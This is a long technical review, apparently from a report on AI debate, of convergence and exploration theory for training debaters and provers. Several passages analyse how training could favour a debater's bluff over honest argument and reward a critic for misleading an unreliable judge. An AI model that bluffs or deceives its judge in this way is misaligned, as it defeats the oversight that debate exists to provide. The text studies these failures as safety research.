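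The theorem places no condition on p0, because a softmax gives every action positive probability. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

Mei and colleagues showed that, for a single choice among several actions, the shortfall from the best payoff after t updates is at most about 1/(c² · t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. Since c can't exceed that action's initial probability, p0, the bound is no smaller than about 1/(p0² · t). With p0 = 0.0001, it is uninformative for the first 100 million updates. In the two-strategy example, escape takes about 25,000 updates at their step size of 0.4, so the bound is very loose there.

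With more than two strategies, the best one can lose probability during training, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. Mei and colleagues ran an example with three actions that had payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they started at 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action.

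In debate, the three actions could be an honest argument, a bluff that nearly always works and a poor argument. From the bad start, the average payoff is about 0.15, so the honest argument and the bluff both do far better than average. The bluff is five times as common as the honest argument, and its score rises more than four times as fast. By the time the bluff dominates, the average payoff is close to 0.9, and the honest argument's advantage over that average has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.1. The honest argument's probability also falls while the bluff takes over. The same process could explain why the models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues became less likely to make the rare winning switch.

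For the natural gradient, the bound depends on the initial policy through a logarithm. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues starts from the KL divergence between the best policy and the initial one (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). When the best policy always takes the same action, this divergence equals ln(1/p0), which matches the two-strategy calculation. Their main bound assumes that all actions start out equally likely, so ln(1/p0) becomes the logarithm of the number of actions. It also assumes that advantages are known exactly. When advantages are estimated, the error term depends on how well the training data cover the situations that the best policy reaches.

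Plain softmax policy gradient can be very slow even with good coverage and exact gradients. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions per state. All actions start out equally likely, and training begins equally often from every state. Even so, getting within 0.07 of the best average payoff takes at least on the order of |S|^(2^(k·H)) updates, where |S| is the number of states, H is the effective length of an episode and k is a constant.

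The problem is a chain of states in which the right action in one state depends on what the policy will do in later ones. Until training has learned the right later behaviour, it lowers the probability of the right action in the earlier state, and the two-strategy equation explains why recovery is slow. Each key state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two places before it. If the first takes 1,000 updates, the next times in this sequence are about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates, ignoring constants.

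Li and colleagues designed this chain to be difficult, and their proof gives no reason to think that a typical debate has its structure. But their result does mean that a developer can't infer from a reasonable initial policy and wide coverage of states that plain policy-gradient training will finish in a practical time. Training time also depends on the structure of the rewards, and debate has the delayed rewards that Li and colleagues identify as part of the difficulty.

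A common remedy is to add a term to the objective that penalises small action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues show that a strong penalty reduces the convergence time to a polynomial in the number of states and actions. In their proof, the penalty keeps the probability of every better-than-average action at 1/(2K) or more, where K is the number of actions. This bound is useful with ten actions, but when an action is any message a debater could write, 1/(2K) is effectively zero. Mei and colleagues prove a faster rate for the more common entropy bonus, a milder reward for staying random. They caution that the bonus isn't a satisfactory solution to the exploration problem, because the exploration it encourages doesn't depend on what the learner is still uncertain about.

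### Vanishing gradients in language models

The theorems for softmax tables have a close counterpart for language models. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's outputs for that prompt all earn nearly the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. The size of this gradient is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power of two-thirds.

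In the two-strategy example, the standard deviation is Δ · √(p(1 − p)), or 0.005 at the start. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues show that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of one over the squared standard deviation, or 1/(p0 · Δ²) here. This lower bound depends on p0 in the same way as the escape time. Supervised training on correct answers takes time of only about the logarithm of one over the standard deviation.

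To test whether reinforcement learning fails only because it doesn't sample good outputs, researchers trained small classifiers on tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. For some inputs, the correct label was one that pretraining had taught the model not to give. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached it quickly.

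They also found many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. On one of these datasets, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. None of nine runs with higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or an entropy bonus exceeded 0.08. Adding a supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 40% of the usual steps and labels for 1% of the inputs, preserved 96% of that reward.

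These models were GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, and a modern base model gives far more varied answers to such questions. But the theorem doesn't depend on model size, and it applies to each prompt separately. An average win rate would hide the fact that a debater could improve steadily on questions where it makes both honest and dishonest arguments, while questions where it always argues dishonestly contribute almost nothing to the update. Supervised training could help if someone can supply honest arguments, which is hardest on the questions debate is meant for.

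Counting how often verdicts differ isn't a reliable way to check for a learning signal. If the judge decided every debate by tossing a coin, the verdicts would vary as much as possible, but the expected gradient would be zero. The gradient depends on differences in average payoff between arguments, so a developer would need to have the judge evaluate the same arguments repeatedly to separate those differences from the judge's noise.

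The theorem is also relevant to whether the natural gradient's logarithmic rate carries over to language models. Li and colleagues suggest that this rate helps explain the practical success of PPO, a widely used training algorithm derived from the natural gradient. Razin and colleagues show that, at the start of each round of PPO updates, PPO's expected gradient equals the plain gradient and so vanishes under the same conditions. It is therefore unsafe to assume that PPO learns as fast as the natural gradient when honest play is rare.

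### Five necessary moves

The calculations so far treat honest play as a single choice, but in a debate an honest argument takes several messages, whose probabilities multiply. Suppose the argument needs five particular moves, and the debater makes each with probability 0.1 if the earlier ones were right. The first full success then takes about 100,000 attempts, or 500,000 messages.

Now suppose someone confirms each correct move before the debater goes on to the next. The debater tries about ten first moves until one is right, keeps it, tries about ten second moves, and so on. It finds the complete argument after about 50 messages.

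When only the final verdict is rewarded, an attempt with four correct moves out of five earns the same reward as one with none. The policy gradient for each move is therefore multiplied by the probability that the other four are also right. At the start, that probability is 0.1^4, so the gradient is 10,000 times weaker than it would be if the other four were already reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a longer chain of the same kind. The learner has four actions at each of H steps and is rewarded only if it reaches the end. If it picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every step, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), which for 100 steps is about 10^−12. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the objective don't easily escape this flat region either. With sampled debates, the estimated gradient would almost always be exactly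 zero.

They note that this difficulty is specific to policy-gradient methods and similar searches. Algorithms that track which states they have visited and seek out new ones solve the chain in polynomial time. But the chain has only H + 2 states. Even a debate with ten possible messages at each of five turns has 100,000 complete transcripts, and a method that tries to visit them all is no better than exhaustive search.

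### When a final verdict is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is a theoretical analysis that compares process supervision, where the data show the reward for each step, with outcome supervision, where they show only the total. For data that have already been collected, the two need similar numbers of samples, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. This partly contradicts the five-move example, which suggests that step-by-step feedback is far better than a final verdict.

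The method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the observed totals, then gives these estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs step-by-step data. If the errors before or after a given state varied much, they would show up in the totals, because many trajectories pass through the same state, arriving by different routes and continuing in different ways. A step rated too high might offset one rated too low within a single trajectory, but widely varying errors couldn't cancel in every combination of route and continuation.

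The amount of data needed grows with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the target policy is more likely than the sampling policy to reach a given state and take a given action there. Suppose each correct move in the five-move example added a fifth of a point to the verdict, regardless of the other moves. Then the only relevant state would be the move number. The target policy makes the right move ten times as often as the sampling policy, so the coefficient would be 10 and outcome supervision would work well.

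If the verdict is all or nothing, the state has to record whether every earlier move was right. The target policy always reaches the fifth move with a perfect record and completes the argument, while the sampling policy does so once in 100,000 attempts, so the coefficient is now 100,000. Jia and colleagues point out that this happens in general when a language model's state is its whole context, because the final state contains the entire trajectory, which makes covering states as hard as covering trajectories.

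The theorem is therefore consistent with the five-move example. In the all-or-nothing version, the true reward for each of the first four moves is zero, so revealing the rewards step by step wouldn't help. The 50-message search uses additional information about which moves are correct before they have earned any reward.

Such information can also come from completing the debate many times from each intermediate position and counting how often the debater wins. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages, estimated this way, are valid step rewards, meaning that maximising them leads to the best policy. Estimating them can still take a very large number of completions. After a correct first move, the original debater wins only once in 10,000 completions, so with ten candidate first moves it would take about 100,000 completions to see one win on average, which is no fewer than waiting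 for a complete success would take.

These results concern a fixed dataset, whereas debate training collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses what to try and sees only the final reward. Its algorithm needs on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, where H is the number of steps and C_cov measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy under consideration. The number of episodes also grows with the complexity of the functions the learner uses to predict rewards.

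The bound doesn't depend on p0, because the algorithm explores optimistically. It picks the most favourable reward function that still fits the data, then tries the policy that would be best if that function were correct. Nobody knows how to do this optimisation for a large language model, and ordinary debate training doesn't attempt it. A simpler version, which first fits a reward model and then explores with it, can get stuck and never find a good policy.

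Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome supervision sometimes requires exponentially more episodes than process supervision. In their two-step example, the learner knows how its actions change the state, and each reward depends on d unknown numbers. Existing algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² episodes if the learner sees the reward after each step, but every algorithm needs exponentially many in d if it sees only the total. This is compatible with their upper bound if C_cov is also exponentially large in that problem.

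Debate resembles the unfavourable cases. Its states are whole transcripts, the verdict may not reward partial progress, and with ten possible messages at each of five turns and no restriction on the policies, C_cov is 100,000. The growth is exponential in the number of moves that must be right, so its severity depends on how many moves are necessary. If three of the ten messages at each turn are good enough, about one full attempt in 400 succeeds. A model that learns from one transcript how to argue in similar ones also needs far fewer samples than these formulas suggest, because, for unrestricted policies, the formulas assume that every transcript must be learned separately.

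Averaging several judge votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, can provide partial credit, but only if mostly right arguments win more votes than mostly wrong ones. Prover–estimator debate also gives rewards each round, before the final verdict. These reward Alice for exposing inconsistencies in Bob's estimates, but they don't confirm that her last move was correct.

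## Coverage conditions for one learner and for two opponents

In the all-or-nothing version of the five-move debate, the complete argument was 100,000 times as likely under the target policy as under the sampling policy, so the coverage coefficient was 100,000. Theorists use such coefficients to bound how much data or computation a learner needs. The requirements become stricter when two learners train against each other, because each player's rewards depend on what the other samples.

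### Maximum and average ratios

Suppose that a base model has three possible arguments on some question, and that the target policy uses only the two honest ones.

| Argument | Target policy | Base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof (honest) | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Counterexample (honest) | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| False claim | 0% | 69.9% | 0 |

The maximum coefficient is 100. The average, weighted by how often the target policy uses each argument, is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7.

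A learner can imitate the target exactly by drawing arguments from the base model and keeping each one with a probability proportional to its ratio. The maximum ratio determines how many arguments it must draw, which here is an average of 100 for each one it keeps. The average ratio determines how precisely one can estimate the target's payoff by reweighting the base model's debates. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard error of 0.1 takes at most about 1,270 debates.

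If either honest argument would win, both figures overstate how hard it is to find one. The base model argues honestly in 30.1% of debates, so an honest argument appears after 3.3 debates on average. The coefficients are larger only because this target uses the counterexample so often. If the target used the two honest arguments in the same proportions as the base model, both coefficients would be 3.3. In general, if the base model argues honestly with probability p0, the average waiting time for an honest argument is 1/p0, and any policy that always argues honestly has maximum and average coverage coefficients of at least 1/p0. A policy that keeps the base model's proportions has coefficients of exactly 1/p0.

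### Coverage by a dataset, a base model or any sampler

A learner with a fixed dataset can't try anything new, so the data must already contain what it needs. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most common requirement, concentrability. It uses the ratio of how often a policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there to how often the dataset contains that combination. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio over all situations, actions and policies under consideration. The requirement is demanding because the data must cover bad policies as well as good ones.

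A base model is more flexible than a dataset because a developer can keep drawing samples from it, but its coverage is fixed by the probabilities it assigns. Xie and colleagues instead ask whether any sampling distribution could provide enough coverage, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment. Their coverability coefficient is the lowest concentrability coefficient that any distribution can achieve.

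Coverability depends on how different the possible policies are. It was 100,000 in the earlier example with ten messages at each of five turns, because nothing restricted the policies. If a debater could only choose among 20 fixed styles of argument, coverability would be at most 20, however many transcripts there are, because picking a style at random gives every trajectory at least a twentieth of the probability it has under any single style.

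A learner can benefit from low coverability without knowing which distribution achieves it. Xie and colleagues prove this for GOLF, an existing algorithm. GOLF keeps every value function (a prediction of future reward) that is consistent with the data so far and acts on the most optimistic one. After T episodes of H steps, with total reward per episode between 0 and 1, its average shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of H · √(C/T), where C is the coverability coefficient. This bound omits logarithmic factors, one of which depends on the number of value functions. For five steps and a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives about 50,000 episodes when C is 20 and 250 million when C is 100,000.

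The theorem also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that using any value function in the set to calculate the values one step earlier gives a function that is also in the set.

A weaker condition requires only that some distribution cover the best policy. Such a distribution always exists, because the best policy generates one, so its existence can't help a learner find that policy. Xie and colleagues confirm that this condition is not enough for efficient exploration, although it can be enough when the learner receives data from such a distribution in advance.

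Coverability and base-model coverage can therefore differ greatly. If the base model uses the honest style once in a million debates, the coverability coefficient for the 20 styles is still at most 20. GOLF would try the honest style as long as the data had not ruled it out as the best, while ordinary policy-gradient training would have to wait for the base model to sample it.

### Samples and verdicts as separate costs

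Low coverability limits how many episodes a learner needs, but choosing those episodes can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure data and computation separately for language models, by counting how many responses the learner asks to have scored and how many it samples from a model, respectively. In debate training, scoring a response would mean running a debate and getting a verdict.

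Their learner maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Their coverage coefficient C is the maximum ratio of a response's probability under this policy to its probability under the base model. If rewards are between 0 and 1, C can't exceed e^(1/β).

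This ceiling can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose honest arguments get a reward of 1, dishonest ones get 0, and p0 is 1 in 1,000,000. With β = 0.1, C is only about 22,000, but the target policy argues honestly 2.2% of the time. For the target policy to argue honestly half the time, β has to fall to about 0.072, which raises C to 500,000.

Foster and colleagues prove that any learner that handles every problem with a coefficient up to C must meet one of two conditions. Either it has at least an eighth of all possible responses scored, or it draws at least on the order of min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)) samples, where d is the number of features that describe a response. In the hard case, only one hidden response earns the reward, and the base model rarely produces it. The learner can sample until that response appears, or it can search for a policy that makes the response likelier,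 which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. The bound stops growing with C once C exceeds e^(1/(2β)), the square root of the ceiling on C, so it does not establish that C samples are necessary above that level.

A learner may still need few verdicts. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm applies to policies that are a softmax of a linear function of known features. It draws pairs of responses from the base model and has a pair scored only if its features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. It then fits a reward model to the scores and uses that model to select among new base-model samples, ignoring its predictions for kinds of response that have rarely been scored. The number of scored responses doesn't depend on C, but the number of samples is proportional to C.

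The other factors in the bound are large. With ten features and both β and the permitted shortfall at 0.1, the formulas give about 10,000 scored responses and C × 10^10 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Online DPO, a common method that scores samples from the current policy, can need on the order of C scored responses. Like Online DPO, debate training learns only from what the current policy produces, so it needs more samples and more verdicts when an honest argument is rare.

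Foster and colleagues show that, for linear softmax policies, no change to the training objective that makes the policy explore more can fix this in general. If the learner scores only responses drawn from policies in that family, no algorithm can keep both the number of scored responses and the running time polynomial, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. In their construction, a policy nearly always gives the same useless response unless its parameters come close to solving a hard logic problem. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling, because filtering the base model's samples produces a distribution outside the family. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an exploration bonus may still help in a particular debate task.

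Exploring one step at a time can reduce the relevant coefficient, from 100,000 to 10 in the five-move example. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial in the maximum ratio for a single step. It can return to a partial response and continue from there, which is easy in debate if the opponent and judge are models. But the algorithm assumes the best policy is a linear softmax at every step, which requires features that indicate how promising each continuation of a partial argument is. An all-or-nothing verdict doesn't provide that information, so someone would have to build it into the features.

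### Low training loss with poor coverage

These bounds take the base model's coverage as given. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, can be a misleading guide to that coverage.

Suppose that 1% of the responses in the relevant training data make a particular honest argument. Model A predicts everything else almost perfectly but gives this argument a millionth of its true probability. Its excess loss over a perfect predictor is about 0.13 nats per response (nats are units based on the natural logarithm). Model B gives every response in the data half its true probability and puts the rest on nonsense, for an excess loss of 0.69 nats. Yet Model B makes the honest argument once in 200 attempts, while Model A makes it once in 100 million. Excess loss averages the logarithm of the coverage ratio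 (the true probability divided by the model's) over the data, so even an enormous shortfall on a few responses adds little to it.

Chen and colleagues replace this average with a coverage profile. For N attempts, it gives the share of responses in the data distribution that are at least N times more likely under that distribution than under the model. At N = 1,000, this uncovered share is 1% for Model A and zero for Model B. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile was also a better predictor than the loss of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed.

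A low excess loss guarantees some coverage, since the uncovered share is at most the excess loss divided by ln(N/e), where N is the number of attempts. This guarantee is useless for long responses. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token accumulates 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees an uncovered share of at most 10% only if N exceeds 10^43.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a much better bound for the model that maximises the likelihood of n training examples, assuming that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. For a class with d parameters, the uncovered share is at most on the order of d/n, and response length affects the bound only through logarithmic factors. The excess loss, however, can grow in proportion to response length even for a class with one parameter. The coverage bound is close to the best possible for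 this training method, because for some classes the uncovered share stays on the order of d/n until N is extremely large.

This leaves a gap for debate, because the rare honest arguments may be in the uncovered share. Chen and colleagues give the example of a binary outcome that rarely occurs. If it is missing from the training data, the fitted model assigns it zero probability. The excess loss is then infinite, but the uncovered share is only the outcome's true probability. Suppose the outcome is an honest argument that makes up one in 10 million examples, and the model trains on 1 million examples. There is a 90% chance that the argument never appears in the data. If it doesn't appear, the coverage profile would look nearly perfect, but p0 would be zero. Unlike this two-outcome model, a language model can generalise from similar arguments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will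 generalise to the arguments a debate needs.

If honest arguments make up a share q of the data, the failure rate on them can be as high as the uncovered share divided by q. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only when d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, is well below q. With 1,000 parameters and q = 1 in 10,000, that requires well over 10 million examples.

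Training may also fall short of the maximum-likelihood model. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size leaves an uncovered share on the order of H/(T · ln N), where H is the response length and T is the number of steps. In this case, longer responses need proportionally more steps. Normalising each gradient removes the dependence on length.

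### Two opponents and the pair nobody played

In a game between two learners, even data that cover the best strategies of both players may not be enough to find them. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove this with a pair of games that differ in only one payoff. With debate moves in place of their abstract actions, Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob challenges | Bob concedes |
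|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alice bluffs | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

Alice wants a high number and Bob wants a low one. In game 1, a challenge exposes a bluff, so at equilibrium Alice is honest and Bob challenges. In game 2, challenging a bluff backfires on Bob, so at equilibrium Alice bluffs and Bob concedes.

Suppose a dataset contains every pair of moves except a challenged bluff. It includes the equilibrium of both games, but it would look the same in either one. If the learner's Alice is honest with probability x and its Bob challenges with probability y, the two players' gains from switching strategies would total at least (1 − x)/4 + (1 − y)/4 in game 1 and at least x/4 + y/4 in game 2. These two bounds sum to 0.5, so in at least one of the games the strategies are at least 0.25 away from equilibrium, however much data of this kind the learner has.

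Unilateral concentration is sufficient. It requires the data to cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other player. Cui and Du prove that nothing weaker is enough in general, even in games where the players take turns. If honesty is the equilibrium of a debate, the data must include the honest Alice against every possible Bob and the equilibrium Bob against every possible Alice. With ten possible messages at each turn and five turns per side, that is about 200,000 of the 10 billion possible transcripts. Covering only the equilibrium strategies played against each other would take a single transcript.

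With this coverage, the algorithm of Cui and Du comes within about √(C · S · A · B · H³/n) of equilibrium. C is the maximum ratio of a required pairing's probability in play to its probability in the data, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions, H is the number of steps and n is the number of samples. In a single exchange with ten messages per player, unilateral concentration requires 19 of the 100 pairs. If the data are spread evenly over those 19, C is 19, and reaching a total gap of 0.1 takes about 190,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

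### A prover and a critic who learn together

Debate training produces its own data, so each player's exploration affects what the other can learn. For example, consider a small game in which a prover makes an honest claim with probability p and a false one otherwise. A critic tries to refute the claim with probability c and concedes otherwise. The prover receives −1 if the critic refutes a false claim and +1 in all other cases, and the critic receives the opposite.

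| Prover's payoff | Critic refutes | Critic concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claim | +1 | +1 |
| False claim | −1 | +1 |

An honest claim always earns the prover 1. A false claim earns 1 − 2c on average, so the prover gains 2c by being honest. Conceding always earns the critic −1. Refuting earns 1 − 2p on average, so the critic gains 2(1 − p) by refuting.

Each player's reward gap therefore depends only on what the other player does. Both gaps arise when a false claim is refuted, which happens with probability (1 − p)c.

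| Honest claims, p | Refutations, c | Prover's gain, 2c | Critic's gain, 2(1 − p) | Debates per refuted false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 101 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 99% | 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 101 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10,000 |

If both players follow the plain policy gradient and start at 1%, the critic learns first. After about 27 time units, it refutes half the time, while the prover is still honest in only 1.1% of debates. The prover needs roughly another 27 units to reach 50%. If the critic instead starts at 1 in 10,000, the prover takes more than 2,500 units, even though it still starts at 1%. So the prover's initial probability of honesty, p0, isn't enough to predict how long training will take.

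The critic's training signal weakens as the prover becomes more honest. A critic that starts at 1% takes 27 units to reach 50% against a prover that always lies, but about 2,700 against one that is honest 99% of the time. This is also why Irving and colleagues worried that honest debaters would forget how to refute lies.

In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the prover is always honest, but training can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. If the critic never samples a refutation, c is zero and the prover gains nothing by being honest. The critic's sampled gradient is also zero, because it has only conceded. Neither policy then changes, even if every claim is false and the critic could gain 2 points per debate by refuting.

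The obstacle comes partly from the learning method. A pessimistic algorithm, such as the one by Cui and Du, assumes the worst about combinations missing from its data. It could choose honesty without seeing a refuted lie, because an honest claim is sure to earn 1 and a false claim might earn less. A policy gradient makes no such assumption about unsampled moves.

The example also assumes a perfect judge. If attacks instead succeed against 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, the prover's gain from honesty falls to 1.2c. When the prover is honest 99% of the time, the critic's gain from attacking is about 0.41 instead of 0.02, but 96% of that comes from successful attacks on true claims. With an unreliable judge, a critic facing an honest prover still gets a strong learning signal, but mostly for misleading the judge.

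### Two policy-gradient learners

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives conditions under which two policy-gradient learners approach equilibrium. Each player sees the state, its own actions and the rewards, and treats its opponent as part of the environment. If both learn at the same rate, their strategies can cycle even when they know the exact gradients. The theorem therefore requires one player to learn much more slowly than the other.

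The minimax mismatch coefficient measures coverage for two opponents. It pairs each strategy of either player with the other player's best response, then finds the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the resulting play visits a state to how often training episodes start there. If there are several best responses, it uses the one that makes this ratio smallest. The coefficient is the largest result over all strategies of both players. It considers every possible opponent because a learner has to respond to whatever opponents appear during training, not only to the equilibrium one. Bounding it is still a weaker condition than concentrability, which requires coverage of every pair of strategies.

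The theorem shows that, on average over the run, the slow player's policies come within ε of the equilibrium payoff against the worst possible opponent. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the mismatch coefficient and the numbers of states and actions, and it also depends on how likely the game is to end at each step. Daskalakis and colleagues set the slow player's step size proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's steps are about 32,000 times smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which follows the same idea with a much smaller difference in speed.

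Ordinary debate training doesn't meet the coverage condition. Every debate starts with just the question, so later transcripts have zero probability as starting points and the mismatch coefficient is infinite. Starting some episodes in the middle of a debate would make the coefficient finite. If the starting points were spread evenly over 100,000 transcripts, including every one that the best responses reach, the coefficient would be at most 100,000.

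Choosing starting points can also help the critic in the small game. If a tenth of its training debates begin with a false claim supplied by the developer, its gain from refuting never falls below 0.2, however honest the prover becomes. The developer needs a supply of false claims that resemble the ones a dishonest prover would make.

Both players must also sometimes choose an action at random. This keeps the gradient estimates stable when each state has a few actions, but a message chosen at random from all possible messages would almost never be a useful argument.

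### Learning with best-response oracles

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen and colleagues assume a best-response oracle, so a player does not have to wait to sample a useful argument. In the prover–critic game, the oracle would give the critic a refutation as soon as the prover made a false claim, even if the critic's own policy had never sampled one.

Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader achieves the √(T · ln N) bound. In each round, the player adds up what every action would have earned so far, adds random noise to the totals, and plays the action with the highest result. The noise stops the opponent from predicting the player's choice exactly. Chen and colleagues also develop an algorithm for games that are not zero-sum, but it needs many oracle calls per round. Debate is zero-sum, so the simpler method is enough.

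With 100-bit messages, there are about 10^30 possible actions, so ln N is about 69. By the formula, bringing average regret down to 0.1 takes around 7,000 rounds. Chen and colleagues also analyse a game in which only a few messages earn the full reward and all others earn at most ε. They compare this to debate, where only relevant sentences can help. Ignoring constants, over 7,000 rounds the player would use the low-reward messages in at most a fraction of about 0.1 + ε of rounds, even if only one message in 10^30 is useful.

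No learner could find that message so quickly by sampling. If a developer replaced the oracle with a base model that produces the best reply once in a million attempts, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 3 million samples per call, or 21 billion over 7,000 rounds. Someone would also have to evaluate the samples to recognise the best one. Foster and colleagues note that being able to sample from a model is not, in general, equivalent to being able to find its best response. Their lower bound applies to learners that can only sample.

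Chen and colleagues tested the idea of adding noise in debates where gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave feedback and assigned each answer a probability, which served as the reward.

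In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next token. One variant added random noise to the probabilities each debater saw, another made the debaters sample their words more randomly, and a third did both. All three variants raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combined one did so significantly (p = 0.045, one-sided). Correcting for the three comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, so the result is weak evidence.

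The experiment is also quite far from the theory. The theory uses an oracle that compares every possible message, but each debater in the experiment wrote one argument in response to a prompt. The theory also adds separate noise to each message's total payoff, while the experiment added noise only to the probabilities shown to the debaters. No model's weights changed. The experimenters assigned the correct answer to one side in every debate, so no debater had to discover that arguing for the truth would win.

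## Starting conditions in prover–verifier training

Prover–verifier training replaces the two debaters with a single prover. The prover answers a question, offers a proof, and earns a reward if a verifier accepts the proof. The verifier can be a fixed program or a second model that learns alongside the prover. If a fixed verifier never accepts a false proof, a prover that explores too little will leave true answers unproved, but every accepted answer will still be correct. A learned verifier may accept false proofs of a kind absent from its training.

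### Proofs for a fixed verifier

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to prove to a hand-written verifier that their answers are correct. Its main example is finding the greatest common divisor. A prover claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and sends the coefficients 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide this difference, so none can be larger than 53. If the prover claimed that the answer was 1, the division check would succeed, but no integer coefficients would produce 1, because every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

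A verifier is complete if an honest prover can always get it to accept a correct answer. It is sound if it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the prover does. For the divisor program, s is zero. Training changes only the model's verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer and proof on a question drawn from some distribution. The conference version of the paper is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* because soundness holds for every question, while verifiability is an average.

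When s is not zero, it must be much smaller than the verifiability. Suppose a model proves correct answers to 1% of questions and answers the rest wrongly, and s is also 1%. Almost half of the accepted answers could then be wrong. Running the verifier twice with fresh randomness would reduce s to 0.01% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong to about 1%.

### Two ways to train the prover

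In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce proofs that the verifier has already accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes each accepted attempt more likely but does not update on rejected ones.

Amit and colleagues prove convergence only for transcript learning. Their proof tracks the agreement A, the probability that the model's answer and proof match a demonstrated transcript token for token. Verifiability is at least A, because the verifier accepts every demonstration. The theorem makes four assumptions:

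- A is a concave function of the weights, so its graph never rises above any of its tangents;
- the gradient of any token's log-probability has size at most B;
- some setting of the weights within distance D of the starting point achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2;
- the prover sends at most C tokens.

Training on 4 · (C · D · B)²/ε² transcripts then gives an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε.

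The theorem's assumptions imply a minimum starting agreement, although the theorem doesn't state one. If the agreement A starts at A0, its gradient there has size at most A0 · C · B. Because A stays below its tangent, moving a distance D can raise it to at most A0 · (1 + C · D · B). For the agreement to reach 1 − ε/2, A0 must be at least (1 − ε/2)/(1 + C · D · B). For ε = 0.1, the required number of transcripts is at least 3.5 million if the starting agreement is 1 in 100, and at least 360 trillion if it is 1 in 1,000,000.

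This dependence arises because the analysed algorithm multiplies each update by the probability the model already assigns to the demonstration. Ordinary supervised training maximises the logarithm of that probability, which removes the factor, so even a very unlikely demonstration produces a full-sized update. The theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic objective. Amit and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy the concavity assumption.

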